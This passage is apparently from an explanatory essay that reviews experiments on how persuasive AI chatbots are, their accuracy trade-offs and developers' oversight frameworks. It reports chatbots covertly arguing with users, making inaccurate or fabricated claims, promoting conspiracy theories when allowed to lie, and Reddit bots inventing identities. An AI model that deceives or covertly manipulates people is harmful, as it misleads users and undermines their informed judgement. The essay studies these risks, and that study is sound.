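Suppose the campaign shows this ad to 130 million Americans. If 0.9% of them have a conversation and 5% of those permanently switch sides, the campaign gains about 57,000 votes nationwide. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would double that number, but so would raising the response rate to 1.8%, which sounds much easier.

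Chen and colleagues also estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign ads, and Simon cites the estimate as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap. But the comparison rests on assumptions that favour chatbots. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the 1% for ads but assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect. If they had used 14%, ads would have cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots.

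Newer models have made chatbots somewhat more persuasive relative to campaign ads. The 2025 paper found the two about equally persuasive, but by March 2026 Chen, Kalla and Le had found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that the latest models outperformed ads. This increases the effect of each conversation but not the number of people who have one.

A campaign could avoid the problem by influencing people through a chatbot they already use for other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

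Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

This is the best evidence the sceptics have, because it measures a campaign's likely opportunities to persuade people as well as the chatbot's ability to do so. It also confirms Hackenburg's basic finding, since the open conversation worked very well. It is less clear how far the small covert effect generalizes, because it was measured on only one policy, and a subject that seldom comes up gives the chatbot few chances to argue. People may ask a chatbot about an election much more often in the month before they vote than they ask about economic policy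 in an ordinary week, and an operator with fewer scruples could have the bot raise the subject itself. Even a one-point effect could matter if it applies to everyone who uses a popular chatbot, because some elections are decided by less.

Tadepalli argues that if these models were superhuman persuaders in practice, there should be signs of it by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use them. Tadepalli finds none. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional.

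The absence of visible effects is some evidence, but it is weaker than it first appears, because a shift of a point or two is very hard to find in an election result, particularly if both sides are using the same tools, and people running covert operations try to hide them. Linch also argues that experiments might understate the danger because researchers have to behave ethically. When a team from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum, the accounts were better at changing minds than 98% of human users, partly because they invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

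### What Hackenburg and colleagues concede, and what campaigns are doing

There is less disagreement on this question than the headlines suggest. The AI Security Institute, in its own summary of the levers study, calls it unclear how far people would have such conversations voluntarily outside a survey. According to the petition study, payment gave it "captive attention", and the main obstacle to influencing behaviour may be getting people to engage rather than choosing the right technique. Rand, who also worked on the *Nature* paper, calls engagement "a high bar to clear" in an article that The Good Men Project republished. Tappin, another co-author, titled a 2025 preprint *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*.

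Hackenburg and colleagues do not accept that this makes the risk hypothetical. The expert study cites three sources as evidence that campaigns and covert operations already use AI in two-way text conversations: a July 2026 NPR report about political text messages, a case study by Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of its models. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, the AI Security Institute (2026) also cites reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of influence operations using it to produce material in many languages. The institute says that we can't judge from such examples how effective the influence is. The Wisconsin case study is also a weak source on whether the messages won any votes, because Convos published it itself.

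Texting is a more serious possibility than a chatbot that waits for visitors. The campaign starts the conversation, on a device the voter checks all day, and can message everyone on its list at very little cost. Most people will ignore the first message, as they ignore ads. Those who reply will probably get a few short messages rather than 14 minutes of dense argument. In the expert study, the AI lost its lead over the debaters when messages were short.

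## Accuracy, concentrated power and Hackenburg's proposals for oversight

If chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them facts, it matters whether those facts are true. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the chatbots' claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the same claims, and their ratings agreed closely with the model's (a correlation of 0.84).

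Claims were less accurate in the most persuasive setups. With the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The same prompt reduced GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third.

The team also estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if someone used every method at once. They used part of the data to find the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personalization and post-training, and the rest to measure their effect, so that lucky combinations wouldn't inflate the result. This maximum-persuasion chatbot moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It moved people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points.

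It made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30.0% of them were inaccurate (29.7% in the July 2025 preprint). In the average condition, the chatbot made 5.6 claims per conversation, and 16.0% were inaccurate. That works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

### Why accuracy falls

David Rand told Scientific American that a chatbot which runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws and making up claims". Hackenburg gave MIT Technology Review a similar explanation, and a rough calculation supports it. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under other prompts. If 78% of the first 10 claims were accurate and 62% of all 25 were, only about half of the extra 15 were accurate.

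But this can't be the whole explanation. With the same information prompt, GPT-4.5's accuracy was 56% in one experiment and 72% in another. GPT-3.5 is more than two years older and presumably has less factual knowledge, but its share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4.5's.

In the press release for the levers study, Hackenburg and Margetts describe the trade-off as a general tendency for more persuasive models to be less accurate. The paper itself has an important exception. Among the open models that had the same training in conversation, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off appeared when the team or a developer changed how a model was trained or instructed, and even then not every time:

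| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitation training, Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling the largest Llama to use fabricated information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The expert study gives more reason to think developers can avoid the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. Its AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation, far more than the maximum-persuasion chatbot, yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. Others were far less accurate. A very persuasive model can apparently be fairly truthful, but it won't necessarily be.

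### Do false claims persuade?

False claims could be a side effect of making many claims, or they could be part of what persuades people. The last row of the table shows the most direct test. Telling the model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive, which suggests that false claims are a side effect. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about a chatbot that lies fluently and often.

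Two other results from the levers study are consistent with this. Imitation training made the Llama models more accurate without measurably reducing their persuasiveness. Across all conditions, after accounting for the total number of claims, the team found no evidence that making more false claims was associated with greater persuasion.

False claims don't seem to be any more or less persuasive than true ones. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, so people were hardly better than chance at noticing inaccuracy. The feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

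Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The researchers allowed the model to lie. The model could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. People trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the theory than after one that debunked it.

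When Costello and colleagues told the model to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. This fits the finding that imitation training improved accuracy without reducing persuasiveness. Someone with a reasonable case can usually find enough true things to say, while someone arguing for a conspiracy theory can't. An accuracy rule should therefore mainly weaken arguments that depend on falsehoods. It would do much less about a chatbot that argues for a tax cut using only true facts and leaves out the facts against it.

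Instructions to be accurate don't always work, though. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the *Nature* study of voters, Vargiu and Nai warn that differences in models' knowledge can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when the models are told to be truthful. If a model has better information about one side of a dispute, it will make more errors about the other under the same instructions.

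### Who is responsible for the truth

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the AI. They say one of the most important questions raised by their results is whether safeguards can keep up with the technology's ability to persuade.

An alternative is to warn people that they are talking to a machine, which might make them more careful. However, the expert study cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, and the label could even backfire. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion with a model, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued back less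 and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. People may defend their political views more stubbornly than their views on exercise, so these results may not apply to elections.

Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of the conspiracy conversations. But someone has to know about a false claim to correct it, which is difficult when the claim is made in a private chat.

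That leaves builders and deployers, and builders are the more promising of the two. A campaign that wants to mislead people won't instruct its chatbot to be truthful, but the company that trained the model can make it refuse to mislead them. One model in the conspiracy experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Most of the responsibility for preventing the worst uses therefore falls on builders, at least when the deployer is using a commercial model.

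### Two routes to concentrated power

Giving companies this responsibility also gives them power. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence.

In the first, influence goes to whoever can get and use the best systems, probably the governments, corporations and campaigns that already have the most money. They spend heavily on persuasion now, and AI that outperforms professionals could replace the people they employ to write to voters and customers.

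In the second, everyone can use the best systems, and influence goes to the companies that supply them. A supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. Equal access wouldn't prevent this, because both sides in a dispute would depend on the same few companies.

The second route seems harder to deal with. Cheap open models weaken the first, since a group without much money can download one. The second requires only a decision about how a model behaves. Most users couldn't measure how OpenAI's update to GPT-4o changed its persuasiveness and accuracy. A company could make its model argue slightly less well for taxing AI companies, and its users would probably never notice.

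GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracies is an example of the same power. Most people would approve of it, but a private company still decided which beliefs its product would argue for. This complicates the case for making developers responsible, because the more closely they control what their models argue, the more the public has to trust their judgement. Outside evaluators could reduce the problem by having each model argue both sides of the same issues and checking whether one side consistently gets weaker arguments.

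### The case that persuasive AI could help

The expert study also gives two reasons why the same technology might spread influence more widely. A small charity or local activist group can't hire professional canvassers, but it could afford a chatbot that argues better than those canvassers do. And because AI persuades by giving people a lot of information, it might leave them better informed.

Competition for attention limits the first benefit. Even if every charity has an excellent advocate, the one that can afford to reach the most people still has an advantage. Small groups would gain most where they already have an audience, for example when they write to their own members or neighbours.

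The evidence for the second benefit includes a 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus* by Luettgau and colleagues, which Hackenburg describes to Falling Walls as their team's work. They found that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. This is good evidence that talking politics with a chatbot need not leave people misinformed. It is less reassuring about a campaign's chatbot, because a campaign would choose its model and instructions to win votes, and in the levers study those choices often made the information less accurate.

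Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an AI's accuracy should be compared with that of whatever it replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so a chatbot that gets 15% of its facts wrong could be an improvement on a leaflet that gets 30% wrong, but it would be worse than a good newspaper. They also warn that a rapid stream of claims could overwhelm people, who may remember being convinced without being able to work out which points mattered.

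### What Hackenburg asks for

Hackenburg's main proposal in the Falling Walls interview is to make influence on people "a standard axis of AI evaluation", tested as rigorously as other risks. Governments and developers would measure how much a model changes what people believe and do, compare that effect with a meaningful baseline such as human persuaders, and repeat this before, during and after release. In the longer term, Hackenburg wants to extend these measurements to AI's influence on public opinion and on decisions inside organizations.

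This is clearly needed. Linch thinks we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. Testing after release also makes sense, because a test of the original GPT-4o would have missed the jump in persuasiveness that came with its update.

Persuasion tests are expensive because they need people, whereas a hacking test can run automatically. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people required for each model is about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)², where the standard deviation describes how much individual answers vary. If it is 20 points, detecting a jump of 3.5 points, like GPT-4o's, would take about 520 people per model, which any large company could afford. Detecting a 1-point difference would take 6,400. Regular testing could therefore catch big jumps but would miss a series of small ones unless evaluators also compared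 each model with much older versions.

A useful standard would also have to cover both opinions and actions, because the methods that changed opinions most in the petition study were not the most effective at getting people to act. Covering both would make the standard even more expensive.

Hackenburg also calls for attention to post-training. They think the research "locates some responsibility for influence in choices developers make" and that the accuracy trade-off gives developers something specific to monitor. This is the most practical of the proposals, because companies that already check each new version of a model for other problems could also check whether it has become more persuasive and less accurate.

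It doesn't reach people who train small open models outside the companies. Their main obstacle is getting data on which conversations change minds. The UK AI Security Institute appears to take the risk of such training seriously, as its policy prevents Hackenburg and colleagues from releasing most of the expert study's transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could be used to train persuasive models. Withholding the data makes misuse harder, but also makes the results harder for other researchers to check. Withholding it won't stop a government or large platform that can run its own experiments.

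The third idea is to limit how fast chatbots reply and how much they write. Hackenburg calls this "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on", because it removed AI's lead over the debaters. But the restricted AI still moved people by roughly 10 points, compared with about 14 without the restriction.

Few people would accept a 90-second wait and a 50-word answer when they ask for help with a spreadsheet, so a rule imposing such limits would need a way to identify political persuasion and apply only to it. Participants also rated the slowed AI as 7.5 points more human-like, so the limit could help disguise a covert bot on social media.

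It is also unclear whether slowing the flow of facts would make AI worse at getting people to act, because nobody has yet tested the slowed AI on petitions or donations. Arguing with facts about the issue was the weakest strategy in the petition study, and helping people plan how they would act doesn't take 300 words. But Claude raised its large donations with facts about what the money would achieve, so slowing the flow of facts might well have reduced them. Of the three proposals, this one has the most striking experiment supporting it but looks the least useful as a general rule.

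### What governments and companies do now

Hackenburg told Falling Walls that they served as an invited reviewer and that their findings are cited in the second International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by more than thirty governments. The citation doesn't commit any of those governments to testing models for persuasiveness.

OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks, but later dropped it. In the first version, a model at the highest level of concern could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that unconvincing.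 He accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI.

Fortune (2025) also reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the second version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular purpose. If Hackenburg is right about post-training, this further training could make a model much more persuasive.

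Manipulation returned in May 2026 in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Those requirements, rather than the research, seem to have led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but in response to a model's hacking ability.

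Google DeepMind has come closer to what Hackenburg wants. In September 2025, it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model that reaches such a level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps harmful manipulation as a form of misuse.

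The company also tests manipulation in experiments on people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes recording participants' attitudes, then randomly assigning each person to a model told to steer them, a model not explicitly told to, or a comparison without AI. Attitudes and behaviour are measured afterwards. This is much like Hackenburg's own method, though a comparison without AI doesn't test the model against skilled human persuaders. The company still calls the manipulation level "exploratory".

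Both companies' current rules refer to manipulation, but Hackenburg's central finding is that AI mostly persuades by other means. Simon would count deception as manipulation, but a chatbot can make seven false claims in a conversation even if nobody told it to deceive. Google's definition, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), may be broad enough to include this, because it covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors". But it applies only in "identified high stakes contexts", which would presumably include an election but might not include a year of one-sided conversations about housing policy.
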